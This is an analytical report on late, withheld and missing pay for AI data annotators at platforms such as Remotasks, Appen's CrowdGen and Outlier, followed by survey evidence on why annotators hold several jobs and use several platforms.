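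Tan and Cabato's August 2023 investigation for the Washington Post is the best-known account of payment problems at Remotasks. They interviewed 36 current and former freelancers and found that payments were routinely delayed or cancelled, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* noted. Their finding is consistent with notices of late or missing payments on Remotasks' internal messaging platform, but at odds with Scale AI's reply that such problems were "exceedingly rare".

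The investigation is strong evidence that the problem went beyond a few unlucky people. But reporters look for people who have something to tell them, so 36 interviews can't give a failure rate for the whole platform. The internal messages don't depend on who agreed to an interview, but calculating a rate from them would also require the number of successful payments. If Remotasks paid 10,000 people a week and 1% of payments failed, about 100 people would have a reason to complain every week, enough to fill a chat channel with messages.

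Scale AI's reply is just as hard to test, because "exceedingly rare" could mean one payment in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The company may also have been counting fewer kinds of failure than the workers were. For example, a worker who receives 2% of the original amount after a reviewer rejects a task might call that missing pay, but the company might not, because the payment system worked as intended.

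In a similar dispute in Kenya, data labellers told AFP that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company said it had closed accounts for rule breaches and had paid workers for all completed tasks. The two sides may disagree about which tasks were complete, since labellers may count a task as done when they submit it, while the platform may wait until a reviewer accepts it. AFP's account doesn't give the number of people affected or the amount in dispute.

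These workers could also be missing from later surveys. Fairwork had started collecting survey responses only the month before. If it recruited Remotasks workers through the platform's interface, it could not have reached anyone in Kenya who had just lost access.

The labour rights group Equidem surveyed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya in 2025, and some of them said companies had withheld payments, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Brookings doesn't say how many, and the people it discusses include content moderators, whose jobs can be organised quite differently from platform annotation.

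### Why rare failures can affect many workers

The earlier example of weekly payments showed that failures can be rare while many workers still have one. How many do depends on the number of payments they receive. Suppose that each payment has a probability p of failing, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a worker has at least one failure in n payments is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

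If 1% of payments fail, the chance that a worker paid weekly has at least one failed payment in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%, compared with only about 11% for a worker paid monthly. A platform that pays weekly could therefore look worse in a survey than one that pays monthly, even if their payments are equally reliable. But a failed monthly payment would delay about four times as much money.

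The table reverses the formula to show what share of payments would have to be late for 38% of workers to have had at least one late payment, as in Fairwork's 2025 survey.

| Payments each worker has received | Example | Share of payments that are late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Weekly pay for a month | 11.3% |
| 12 | Monthly pay for a year | 3.9% |
| 52 | Weekly pay for a year | 0.92% |
| 104 | Weekly pay for two years | 0.46% |

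The same survey result could therefore mean that one payment in nine is late, or fewer than one in 200. We can't tell which without knowing how many payments people had received. If "exceedingly rare" meant that one weekly payment in a thousand was late, only about 5% of workers would have a late payment in a year.

Non-payment is often better counted by task, because a platform can reject one task and pay for the rest. A translator might do six jobs a year and an annotator 5,000 small tasks. For 31.2% of the translators to have gone unpaid at least once, clients would have to leave about one job in 17 unpaid. For the same share of annotators, it would take only about one unpaid task in 13,000. Fairwork's survey would count both workers in the same way, even though the translator could lose a month's income and the annotator a few cents.

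One worker told Fairwork in 2022 about the stress of having to keep a 99% approval rating. An annotator with that rating who has finished 5,000 tasks has had 50 rejected, and has gone unpaid for all 50 if the platform pays nothing for rejected work.

These calculations assume that failures happen independently, which is probably wrong. Suppose 1,000 people are each due 52 payments in a year and 1% of the payments fail, making 520 failures. If the failures are independent, about 407 people have at least one. If a single breakdown in one week causes all 520, then 520 people have one each. If all the failures fall on people with a lasting problem, such as an unreliable payout route, and each of them has ten, only 52 people are affected.

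Fairwork's survey suggests that at least some workers have repeated payment failures. If each payment had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 1.5% of workers would have three or more failures in a year, and about one in 5,700 would have five or more. Yet either 10% or roughly 4% of the people surveyed, depending on what Fairwork's figure means, called late payment a constant problem. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that many unless late payment was much more common than 1%. More likely, some workers or platforms have far more trouble than others. The people reporting constant problems may be on the freelance sites, so the finding doesn't disprove what Scale AI said about Remotasks, but it does show that an average can hide large differences between workers.

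### Records that would settle the rate

The platforms could probably measure late payment with records they already have. For each payment, they need the amount due, the promised payment date, and the date the payment provider delivered the money. Appen's CrowdGen tracks payments from approval to completion, so Appen should be able to count how many were completed after the 14th of the month. Some delays happen after the money leaves the platform, so the payment provider would have to supply the delivery dates.

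Three percentages would mostly show how often pay is late or missing: the share of payments that arrived late, the share of earned money still unpaid after 90 days, and the share of workers who had either problem within a year. Separate figures for each country would show whether these problems are concentrated in countries with poor payout options. Outlier's statistic on how quickly it resolves pay inquiries can't replace these figures.

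The figures would also have to include closed accounts. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers who each earn $100 a week, and in a year it closes 20 accounts and keeps the $150 in each. It could truthfully say that it paid more than 99.9% of the $5.2 million its workers earned. But 20 people would each have lost a week and a half's pay, and a survey of active accounts only would miss all of them.

Non-payment is harder to measure because the worker and the platform may disagree about what is owed. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a task, the company's records may show that it owes nothing. An outside auditor could review the work and instructions for a random sample of rejected tasks and closed accounts to estimate how often the platform should have paid.

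Scale AI may have unusually detailed evidence for such an audit. Outlier may take screenshots, and noyb alleges that in some cases the platform also records mouse clicks and keystrokes every few seconds, according to the news aggregator Toolradar's summary of reporting by The Record. Scale AI has rejected noyb's allegations. But if the company does use activity records to set pay, an auditor could use the same records to check for underpayment.

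## How payments fail

A finished task can go unpaid because the platform's software breaks, a reviewer rejects the work, the platform closes the worker's account or stops operating in the worker's country, or a payment provider can't deliver the money. Some of these failures delay pay and others cancel it, and workers often can't tell which has happened. A delay can also become a loss, for example if the platform closes the account before fixing the fault.

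| Cause | Usual effect | When the worker loses the money for good |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Delay | The platform's records no longer show the debt |
| Rejected task | Loss of some or all of the pay | At once, unless a redo or appeal succeeds |
| Deactivation | Frozen balance | The platform keeps the balance |
| Platform leaves the country | Delay | The final payment goes to an account the worker can't use |
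| Withdrawal minimum | Delay | The worker never reaches the minimum |

### Appen's move to CrowdGen

The best-documented software fault followed Appen's move to CrowdGen in September 2024. On 22 October CrowdGen (2024) apologised to workers and said it had had unexpected problems transferring the data needed to process payments. Many people got their September pay late. Appen's attempts to repair the data then introduced errors into the amounts shown on workers' dashboards.

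Appen began processing payments every day and sent some people part of their money early. In a statement that month, Appen (2024) acknowledged that the partial payments had "caused some confusion". For example, someone who received $120 when the dashboard showed $300 couldn't know whether the other $180 was late or had never been owed.

CrowdGen said it had processed two-thirds of payments on time, and Appen's chief executive, Ryan Kolln, said "over two-thirds". The subheading of the Guardian article *Contractors training Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's AI systems left without pay* (Taylor, 2024) describes the remainder as nearly a third of Appen's contractors, but the opening lines quoted by OSnews describe it as a third of payments. Appen normally pays each person once a month, so the two shares should be close. Partial payments make them harder to compare, because a worker who got a tenth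 of their money on time might count as paid. Neither share gives the number of people affected, because Appen has about a million registered contractors but owed September pay only to those who had worked that month.

Appen promised to pay the rest by the end of that week. If CrowdGen's current deadline of the 14th already applied, those workers would have been paid 11 to 13 days late. Appen also promised a dedicated channel for disputes about September's hours and said October's pay would arrive on schedule in November.

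Capital Brief's *Appen says it fixed its payment 'fiasco'* reports that some contractors were still chasing overdue money weeks after Appen's payment fault, even though the company had publicly said the problem was fixed. Many contractors said they had received nothing for September, and some doubted that Appen would ever pay them properly.

Both sides may have been describing what they saw. Capital Brief reported faults in timesheets as well as payslips. If the move had deleted 20 hours from someone's timesheet, Appen could have paid for every hour in its records and still owed that person for the missing 20. The worker would then have to prove they had worked those hours.

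Appen's explanation for the delays is believable, since moving payment records between systems is difficult and the company had no obvious reason to want a public failure. But Appen could have left fewer people without money while engineers repaired the data by keeping the old payment system running for another month, or by paying everyone an advance based on their August earnings.

### Alejandra's account

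Alejandra, the Appen worker in Peru, was paid late and also deactivated. She had found Appen on LinkedIn after the pandemic cancelled her cultural project. She told Fairwork that she worked six to nine hours on weekdays and aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, though on some days she made only $1 or $3. Appen paid her promptly and answered her support requests until the move to CrowdGen.

After the move, she could no longer open the reports that showed her earnings and the quality of her work, and her pay was late. She sent several support tickets. In automated replies, Appen mentioned the large number of requests and assured her it was fixing the payment problem. The money came two weeks later. Up to that point, her story closely matches Appen's account of the fault.

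In September 2024, Alejandra earned $30 in a day, the most she was allowed. The next morning, she found that her account on an Appen client's platform had been deactivated. An automated email listed reasons Appen could suspend people, including working from another country, using a virtual private network (VPN, which hides a user's location) and doing poor work. Alejandra said she had done none of these things. Her quality score had slipped from 100% to between 90% and 95%, which might explain the decision if the client wanted near-perfect work, but nobody gave her that reason.

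After two months, Appen replied that the account was under investigation, and after four months she still had no result. She had asked for monthly earnings reports by email because she couldn't get into the client's platform, but had received no answer. Fairwork doesn't say whether Appen owed her anything when the account closed, and without the reports she might not have been able to work it out herself.

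Alejandra dates the move to August 2024 rather than September, and this is only one person's account. But in a closed Facebook group she joined, people from Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Nigeria and the Middle East reported missing pay or sudden removal from projects. These reports don't show how common the problem was, but the range of countries suggests a fault at Appen rather than at one local bank or payout service.

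### Missing invoices and other payroll faults

Appen had trouble with its payment records before CrowdGen. In 2022, contractors told the Australian broadcaster ABC that their invoices had arrived late or gone missing for a whole month, according to People Matters' *AI firm haunted by ghost workers over pay*. One man showed the ABC a dashboard with no invoice for June, which left him unpaid for hundreds of hours of work. An Appen spokesperson, Christina Golden, admitted to invoice problems on one project that year and said the company had already dealt with them. She also pointed to an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Some contractors said they got slow, generic replies when they raised concerns about their pay.

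A hotline is useful for reporting misconduct, but a worker with a missing invoice needs someone to look up their hours and issue a new one, which is hard to request anonymously.

A software fault can also leave a worker unpaid altogether. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, by Rojas, reports that Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, said one company had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. At the rate she was earning in mid-2023, that was at least three months' income. A non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the company, so reporters couldn't ask it for its side. She has worked for Appen, but nothing in her account identifies Appen as the company that owed her the money.

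The three months matter because a worker whose first payment fails may lose her place on the project if she stops working, but if she continues, the platform may never pay her for that work either.

Late invoices can also make a payment delay look shorter than it is when the deadline is counted from the invoice. An annotator at RWS, a translation company that sells AI training data, described a delay on the company's forum in *Overdelayed of the project Diamond and Ruby*. The annotator worked on a first project from 16 September to 2 October, nearly two years after registering. The project manager promised invoices within a week of the project's end, and RWS later promised payment within 15 days of the invoice.

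| Step | Promised date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 9 October | 14 October |
| Payment, counted from the actual invoice | 29 October | Submitted 7 November, according to RWS |
| Payment, if the invoice had been on time | 24 October | Submitted 7 November, according to RWS |

RWS could count this payment as nine days late, but for the annotator it was 14 days late, because the late invoice had also pushed back the payment deadline. A platform that measures delays only from the invoice date will miss the time taken to produce the invoice.

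### Rejected and re-timed work

Workers usually aren't paid for rejected tasks. Remotasks told workers on its website, "You're paid per accepted task", as quoted in NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*. Under that rule, the platform owes money only once it accepts a task. SOMO describes this as a general risk of online task platforms, where contractors get paid only if the client rates the work positively.

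Suppose a chemist submits ten tasks at $6 each. The reviewer accepts seven, sends two back for corrections and rejects one. The chemist expected $60 but gets $42 that week. Of the missing $18, $12 arrives later if the corrections pass, and $6 never comes. The platform may not count either the delay or the loss as a payment failure, since it paid for everything it had accepted.

On hourly projects, a platform can accept the work but pay for less time than the worker spent on it. Outlier tracks working time with Hubstaff software, according to AlgorithmWatch. An Outlier worker in North Carolina said that when the timer stopped, "the whole thing I worked on was scrapped".

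Milagros Miceli, a sociologist in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that it is "super common" for platforms not to pay for tasks they consider incomplete. She added that workers wouldn't call this wage theft, because they have come to see it as a normal part of gig work. If she is right, surveys about non-payment will miss some of it, because workers may not report losses they expect under the platforms' rules.

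A timekeeping mistake is easier to contest than a reviewer's judgement. On long-term CrowdGen projects, workers can check and approve their recorded hours. CrowdGen says anyone who finds a mistake must file a dispute for the exact day it happened. This is manageable if a timer failed one afternoon, but would be much more laborious after a fault like the 2024 migration, which could affect every day of a month. It also doesn't help workers whose hours are right but whose work a reviewer has marked down.

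To meet Fairwork's standard for fair process, a platform has to explain every penalty, including rejections and withheld pay, and say how to appeal. It also has to provide a way to contact a human and let people who have lost access to the platform appeal. Eight of the 16 platforms in the 2025 ratings met the standard, but Fairwork didn't find enough evidence that Appen or Remotasks did. A Brazilian worker told Fairwork that Appen's automated system is often "cruel."

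Two freelance marketplaces in the same ratings have adopted rules that annotation platforms could copy. Elharefa and Terawork both let workers redo rejected work at least once, and Terawork also bans the use of work that the client has rejected. When a reviewer rejects an annotator's label, the annotator currently can't tell whether the platform deleted it or sold it to the client anyway. A similar ban would remove this obvious source of suspicion. There is no evidence here that Appen or Scale AI sells rejected work, but a company that doesn't sell it would lose little by promising not to.

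### Deactivation with money owed

An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they were paid nothing for their work. When their balance was around $5, a week passed without a payment. They kept working, and Outlier suspended their account before paying the $20 to $30 they had built up. Support never properly answered their messages.

Outlier promises to pay every Tuesday, so the first $5 should have arrived within a week. The company may already have been holding the money while it checked the account, or an unrelated fault may have stopped the payment. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but wouldn't answer the specific questions.

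Frequent payments limit how much a worker can lose when a platform closes an account and keeps the balance. On Outlier, a worker who has received every earlier payment can lose about a week's earnings this way. On CrowdGen, a worker could have more than six weeks' earnings outstanding on the morning of the 14th.

Lockouts can also affect many people at once. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reports that at least dozens of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suddenly lost access to their accounts, and some also lost access to money they had already earned. The reporter learned about the lockouts from Turkopticon, a workers' group that could gather cases each worker would have seen as an isolated mistake.

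Workers and platforms sometimes disagree about whether a worker has been locked out. In 7 News' *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen* (2025), Appen denied that it had locked an annotator out of his account for talking to the broadcaster's reporters. It said its logs recorded him first using CrowdGen around 13 September 2024 and then on 11 dates between 1 January and 30 May 2025. This is good evidence that he could log in on those days, but it doesn't show whether he could see tasks or withdraw money.

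Platforms have a reasonable case for withholding pay for dishonest work. If a client has ordered human writing and someone submits text from a chatbot, the platform cannot honestly sell it. But if only the last two of 50 tasks were dishonest, and the platform has already accepted the other 48 and delivered them to the client, it has no obvious reason to withhold pay for those 48.

Remotasks has since introduced Account Deactivation Support, which tells workers how to get an explanation and appeal. This is better than an email with no reasons, but for workers who need the money, it also matters whether the platform pays the undisputed part of their balance during the appeal, as CrowdGen does when hours are disputed. Fairwork's description of the Remotasks process doesn't mention any such payment.

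### Fraud checks and false alarms

Platforms do have a fraud problem. For AlgorithmWatch's investigation of the black market in accounts, reporters posing as a Spanish resident joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account using the supposed resident's phone and identity documents, and claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID. They then tried to buy an account from another seller for $70. He demanded a further $30, which they paid, and then another $50, but they never got the account.

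In another test, the reporters advertised for someone to work on a European account for 40% of the pay. One applicant said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that, besides checking identities, it monitors for suspicious behaviour in real time, investigates flagged accounts and closes them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people. Some of those bans were clearly justified. One man had 40 accounts blocked, so the number of deactivations would overstate the number of people affected.

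A check that rarely makes mistakes can still suspend many honest people, because most workers are honest. Let *f* be the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *a* the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged accounts that belong to honest workers is then

(1 − f) × a / [(1 − f) × a + f × d]

The table uses made-up figures for a check that catches 90% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

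| Fraudulent accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are honest |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 10% | 9% |

Outlier doesn't appear to publish any of the three rates. If a platform with 900,000 honest accounts wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would suspend 9,000 people who had done nothing wrong, and it could still truthfully describe its check as 99% accurate for honest workers.

Some checks are also likely to catch the wrong people. Platforms can easily identify commercial VPNs, so professional account sellers use residential proxies, which make the connection appear to come from an ordinary home. An honest worker who uses a VPN for privacy may therefore be easier to detect than a seller with dozens of accounts. The checks may also catch families who share one account. These families may be breaking the platform's rules, but they have little in common with a criminal network.

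The vague emails that workers complain about serve a purpose, because telling every suspended user exactly what triggered the flag would teach sellers how to avoid it. The man with 40 blocked accounts told the reporters he hadn't worked out what Outlier was detecting, so the secrecy seems to have worked on him. But honest workers get the same emails and can't rebut an accusation that nobody will explain. A human reviewer could ask for a video call or a sample of live work without revealing how the software had identified the account. Such reviews would cost money, and a platform has little reason to pay for them when it can close accounts for free and keep the balances.

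European workers can use data protection law to ask what information a company holds about them. noyb's complaints about Outlier include a claim that Scale AI failed to answer such requests properly, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary written by ChatGPT. Scale AI rejects the claim, but if it is correct, some workers can't see the records that might clear them.

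Closing a rented account can also leave someone unpaid for genuine work. The person in Nairobi who did the tasks relied on the owner for a share of the money. That person has no contract with the platform and, once the account is frozen, probably no way to make the owner pay.

### The closure of Remotasks in Kenya

In March 2024 Remotasks told Kenyan workers by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. It removed them from their projects, and people who tried to open the site got a message that they had been blocked. In the email, Remotasks promised to pay for completed work through the payment account on each worker's profile, according to Sharp Daily, but gave no reason for the closure.

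In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024), Mophat Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker and union organiser in Nairobi, collected testimonies from people who lost their accounts. Okinyi reports that the digital wallet company Airtm emailed some workers in December 2023 to say it was investigating money they had earned through Remotasks, and they found they couldn't withdraw it. Weeks later, Airtm told them it was freezing their accounts because of claims that they had obtained the money improperly, and it returned the funds to Remotasks. Remotasks then closed thousands of accounts in Kenya and other African countries.

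What happened to a worker's money probably depended on where it was when Remotasks ceased operations in Kenya. Remotasks had already sent out any earnings in an Airtm wallet and may have recorded them as paid. The promise in the email should have covered money still on the Remotasks dashboard. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes a user on X who said he had lost his side hustle and a $45 balance. Workers might never have been paid for tasks still waiting for review.

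Remotasks' parent company later told Rojas that it had closed the accounts for rule breaches. This is hard to reconcile with the email, which announced a withdrawal from the whole location and accused no one. Perhaps the company closed some accounts for rule breaches and the rest because it was leaving. The Airtm investigation would fit that explanation if it had started with suspicions about rented or duplicate accounts. Even so, fraud by some workers wouldn't justify taking money from the others.

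The disputed Airtm money is the hardest part for the company to explain. If Remotasks got the money back after sending it, the workers were paid only if it sent the money again another way. The company's bank records and Airtm's would show whether it did. Okinyi is an activist who lost his own Remotasks work, and his account doesn't include the amounts Airtm returned or a response from either company. But it gives a specific sequence of events, which the company's general claim to have paid for all completed tasks doesn't address.

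Several people told Okinyi how the loss had affected them. Chris couldn't pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Ruth had been saving for her newborn baby, and Victor needed money for his sick child's medical bills. Being paid a few months late would have done them much of the same damage.

People in Kenya still wanted the work after Remotasks left the country. AlgorithmWatch advertised a European account, and all six people who offered to do tasks on it were in Kenya. The reporters thought the Remotasks closure might explain why. Scale AI trained many people and then locked them out, so it may have helped supply workers to the black market that Outlier now tries to shut down.

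### Withdrawal limits and payment providers

Workers can be unable to withdraw their pay even when a platform approves it on time. In June 2025 Kenyan annotators complained to 7 News about the minimum amounts they had to earn before they could withdraw their pay from Appen. Appen replied that it understood their frustration, but that payment providers set the minimums, usually to make sure that a withdrawal would cover the transaction fee. It said it was looking for providers with lower minimums, that its wallet let workers choose among the providers available in their region, and that it took no commission on transfers or currency conversion.

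Appen is probably right that payment providers set the withdrawal limits, and it makes little sense for a provider to send 50 cents if the transfer costs a dollar. But Appen chooses the providers and sets the size of its tasks. The annotators told 7 News that Appen had offered them a few cents for photographs of children. At a hypothetical five cents a task, with a $10 withdrawal minimum, a worker would need 200 accepted tasks before receiving anything. If the project ended after 150, the worker couldn't withdraw the $7.50 they had earned until other work brought the balance to $10.

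The limit only delays payment for workers who can find another project, but those who can't in effect lose that money. Appen could prevent this by paying the transfer fee on a worker's last withdrawal when they leave, or by letting people with small balances take a gift card or mobile phone credit instead.

A missed deadline can cause a shorter delay. To be paid on a Thursday, Remotasks workers needed a valid PayPal address in their account before 00:00 UTC on Monday of that week. Someone who corrected a mistyped address after that would have to wait another week, even for work Remotasks had already accepted.

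Payment providers can also cause delays. In a notice titled *Pending payments*, the annotation platform Neevo blamed late payments on several unexpected problems with its payment partners over the previous year. Neevo promised to do everything it could to clear the backlog by the end of February 2025 and to explain payment times more clearly in its terms. The promise covered "concluded and validated jobs", so payment for a job that was still open or awaiting validation wouldn't have counted as overdue, however long ago the worker had finished their part.

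The explanation may be true, but the workers had no contract with most of those partners and couldn't replace them. Neevo could switch providers, pay by another route or negotiate for compensation, while an annotator waiting for money could only write to Neevo, which would have to ask its provider.

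## Why annotators hold several jobs

Some annotators have another job, some work on several annotation platforms, and some do both. If Outlier runs out of tasks, a librarian who trains chatbots only there in the evenings still gets a salary, while a full-time annotator with accounts on five platforms and no other job needs another platform to have work. V, a pharmacist in Spain who joined a focus group for *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, also did tasks on several platforms.

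### Annotators with another job

The fullest count of workers' jobs and platforms is now nine years old. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The survey ran in 2015 and 2017 on platforms for small online tasks, which included annotation but also transcription and questionnaires.

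In 2017, 52% of respondents had another paid job, freelance work or a business. Of these, 32% drew a salary, 33% did part-time, casual or similar work, 25% freelanced, and 10% owned all or part of a business. When asked for their main reason for doing online tasks, 32% of all respondents said they wanted to top up pay from other jobs, and 22% said they preferred to work from home.

In 2015, only 20% gave topping up other pay as their main reason. But the 2015 figures cover only Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, while the 2017 figures also include Prolific, which mainly serves academic researchers. About 44% of Prolific workers were topping up other pay, so adding Prolific probably explains at least part of the increase.

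Among respondents who didn't consider online tasks their main source of income, the tasks still brought in about 37% of household income on average, the same share as their main job.

EnCOre, the European study that V took part in, found much smaller earnings. In spring 2024, its researchers surveyed 577 Prolific users in nine countries. Of these, 56% had an employer, and 34% had a permanent salaried job. About 15% were unemployed and looking for work. Students made up 37% of the sample, and slightly over 40% of the students also had other work. Median earnings from online tasks were 20 to 25 euros a month, too little to live on, so nearly all respondents must have had other income or someone supporting them.

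In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues found that nearly half of data workers had another job, and that almost two-thirds of those jobs were full-time. Their breakdown by gender conflicts with the first figure. It lists 31 of 152 women and 48 of 484 men as having no other job, which would mean that nearly nine in ten people had one. The two figures may come from differently worded questions. Either way, many of the workers combined platform work with another job. Three-quarters of respondents depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills, often even when they had a full-time job.

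The newest large survey is in *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, for which Oxford Economics questioned about 900 annotators in the United States. Scale AI commissioned the work, as Combs (2025) noted in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*. According to Oxford Economics (2025), 94% of respondents were engaged in "other professional and academic activities". Because this category includes academic activities, the share with another job may be lower. Respondents also included people who were job hunting (16%) or looking after a home or family full-time (10%).

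In Mushro's 2025 survey of Latin American annotators, 71.4% had two or more jobs, but that percentage is based on at most 28 people. Together, these surveys make it likely that around half of annotators or more have other paid work. They can't give a precise share, and none used a random sample.

### Annotators on several platforms

Of the workers Berg and colleagues surveyed, 51% had used one platform in the previous month, 28% had used two, and 21% had used three or more. Between 53% and 66% of those recruited through Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific had used more than one, compared with 29% to 38% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. Mechanical Turk had an estimated 100,000 or more tasks available at any time, which may have given its workers less reason to look elsewhere.

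In the EnCOre survey, 41% of respondents had used at least one other platform besides Prolific. Those people had used 3.42 platforms on average, including Prolific, though the median was two. The question covered past use, so someone who tried Appen only once, in 2021, would count. The 41% is lower than the share of Prolific users who had used several platforms in a single month in 2017, even though a lifetime figure should be higher than a monthly one. This may be partly because the 2017 sample included Americans, who often combined Prolific with Mechanical Turk.

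In the EnCOre survey, respondents whose main income came from online tasks had used an average of 2.46 platforms, compared with 1.9 for other respondents.

Counting only the annotation platforms a person uses also misses other ways of earning money online. Almost 90% of the EnCOre respondents had tried at least one of these. Paid survey sites were the most common (60%), while 41% had sold things online and 36% had gambled or bet on sports. Someone who has one annotation account and spends the evening on survey sites works in much the same way as someone with four annotation accounts.

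No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to count how many annotation platforms each worker uses at once. Raymond and colleagues identified 11 major platforms in Egypt and found that workers moved easily between them without much attachment to any, but did not report how many each worker used.

### Why estimates of the main income differ

Surveys disagree widely about how many people rely on platforms for most of their income.

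| Survey | Who answered | Platform work is the main income |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 2017 | Workers on five small-task platforms | 32% |
| *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024 | Prolific users in nine European countries | 17% |
| Fairwork, 2024–25 | Workers on 16 platforms, including freelancers | 58% |

Some of the difference comes from wording. The ILO survey's question was whether online tasks were a person's "primary means of income (i.e. your main job)". A student who earns $50 a month online and has no other work might say no, because $50 a month doesn't feel like a job. When Berg and colleagues looked at what other work people had, they found that 48% had none and another 8% had a second job but earned more from online tasks. By that count, online tasks were the main personal income for 56%, almost the same as Fairwork's 58%.

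The samples also differ. Fairwork's included translators, designers and other freelancers, who may get all their work through a platform. At most 350 of its 776 respondents used small-task platforms. If 350 did, and 32% of them relied on platform work, about 79% of the other 426 would have to rely on it to produce 58% overall. That share is high but believable for people who freelance for a living. Fairwork also left out newcomers, so its sample didn't include people who had tried a platform and quickly given up.

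EnCOre's 17% comes from European users of Prolific, which mostly offers questionnaires and rarely has enough work to live on. These users often have salaries or are studying. A survey of Remotasks workers in Venezuela would probably produce a very different figure.

These percentages don't measure how many people have a second job. Someone can earn most of their money from annotation and still work in a shop on Saturdays, or have no other job and live mainly on a partner's salary.

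### Fuentes, Abdi and the Outlier workers

Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan annotator whose falling pay is described earlier, was working for five platforms at once when AFP interviewed her in 2025. She was 35 and worked from her home in Medellín, Colombia. According to Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers describe their own conditions, she has been a freelance data worker for over ten years. She still doesn't have steady work on one platform. She has had some very lean weeks and has also gone unpaid for months of work, and both could explain why she has five accounts.

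Abdi, the Kenyan who started on Remotasks as a student, later moved to GoTranscript, a transcription site, and then to the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Fiverr. He told Fairwork that he chooses between them depending on what work is available. He has also learned to switch quickly as some kinds of task disappear and others replace them. Online work is now his main income, but most of it is freelancing, so his case is better evidence of how people move on from annotation than of how they combine annotation platforms.

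Other people came to annotation from a profession. In 2026, Down interviewed ten Outlier workers in the UK, the US and Australia for the Guardian. They included journalists, graduate students, teachers and librarians, and many still had those jobs. They wanted extra work at a time when AI was threatening their jobs. "A lot of us were really desperate," one said. Outlier's pay was unsteady and it had occasional mass layoffs, but most of the ten were still accepting assignments.

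Journalists interviewed by Nieman Lab, a Harvard news site about journalism, had turned to Outlier as staff jobs and freelance assignments became scarce. Some used it to supplement their income, and others had left journalism for it. A reporter could easily move from the first group to the second without choosing to, because if her freelance commissions stop, Outlier becomes her only job even though her work there hasn't changed.

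Some annotators hold several jobs even in the best-paid work, at $150 an hour or more. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), journalist Tara Milutis describes a similar mix of workers at this level, including full-time workers who add side jobs outside office hours, professionals facing layoffs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work.

*Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (La Nación, 2026), an article about DiPLab's study of 35 Europeans who work for Outlier, says that thousands of Europeans do this work in their spare time. Carrer's figure from the same research, an average of about 1,200 euros a month, suggests that some of them work far longer hours. Clara, for example, had no other job when she started.

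### What would happen if one platform had steady work

There are at least five plausible reasons why annotators hold several jobs or use several platforms. Each implies a different response if one platform offered a worker as many hours as they wanted at its current rate.

| Reason | What the worker would probably do |
|---|---|
| Low pay | Work more hours, but keep any job that pays better |
| Irregular tasks | Drop the other platforms |
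| Insurance against late pay or deactivation | Keep a second platform or job, even if it pays less |
| Topping up a steady salary | Keep the salaried job and use one platform |
| Variety or flexible hours | Keep whatever combination they enjoy |

Low pay explains well why annotators take a second job, but a lack of tasks better explains why they join a second platform. Someone who needed more money would do more tasks on a platform paying $5 an hour before signing up for one paying $4, unless the first platform had no tasks for them.

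In the ILO survey, 88% of respondents wanted to do more online tasks, by an average of 11.6 hours a week. When Berg and colleagues asked why they weren't already doing more, 58% said there wasn't enough work, 17% said there weren't enough well-paid tasks, and only 12% said they lacked the time. The first two answers overlap somewhat, because someone who ignores every one-cent task may say there isn't enough work.

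Annotators in Egypt also seem to be short of hours. Raymond and colleagues put average platform pay at $1.22 an hour, slightly above the national average of $1.01. But respondents averaged only 12.3 hours a week and earned about $59 a month, well under half the minimum wage of $147. At the same hourly rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month. Many respondents had full-time jobs and couldn't have worked 40 hours on platforms, but steady work would have greatly raised the others' platform earnings even without a pay rise.

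An American on Mechanical Turk told the ILO researchers that they would give up their regular job if the site had enough work to match that job's pay. A Prolific worker would have made it their main site but found too little work there. Both answers fit the explanation that annotators hold several jobs because tasks are irregular. The first also shows that not everyone with a salary sees annotation as a pleasant extra.

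Some annotators do see data work as extra income. D, a construction worker in Northern Ireland, and C, a student in Scotland, told the EnCOre researchers that it was a "side hustle" they did mainly in the mornings before their main occupations. People topping up a salary would be expected to work limited hours around one main job in this way. This explanation also fits the finding that people who didn't depend on platforms used fewer of them. Scale AI's description of Remotasks as extra income is probably accurate for people like D.

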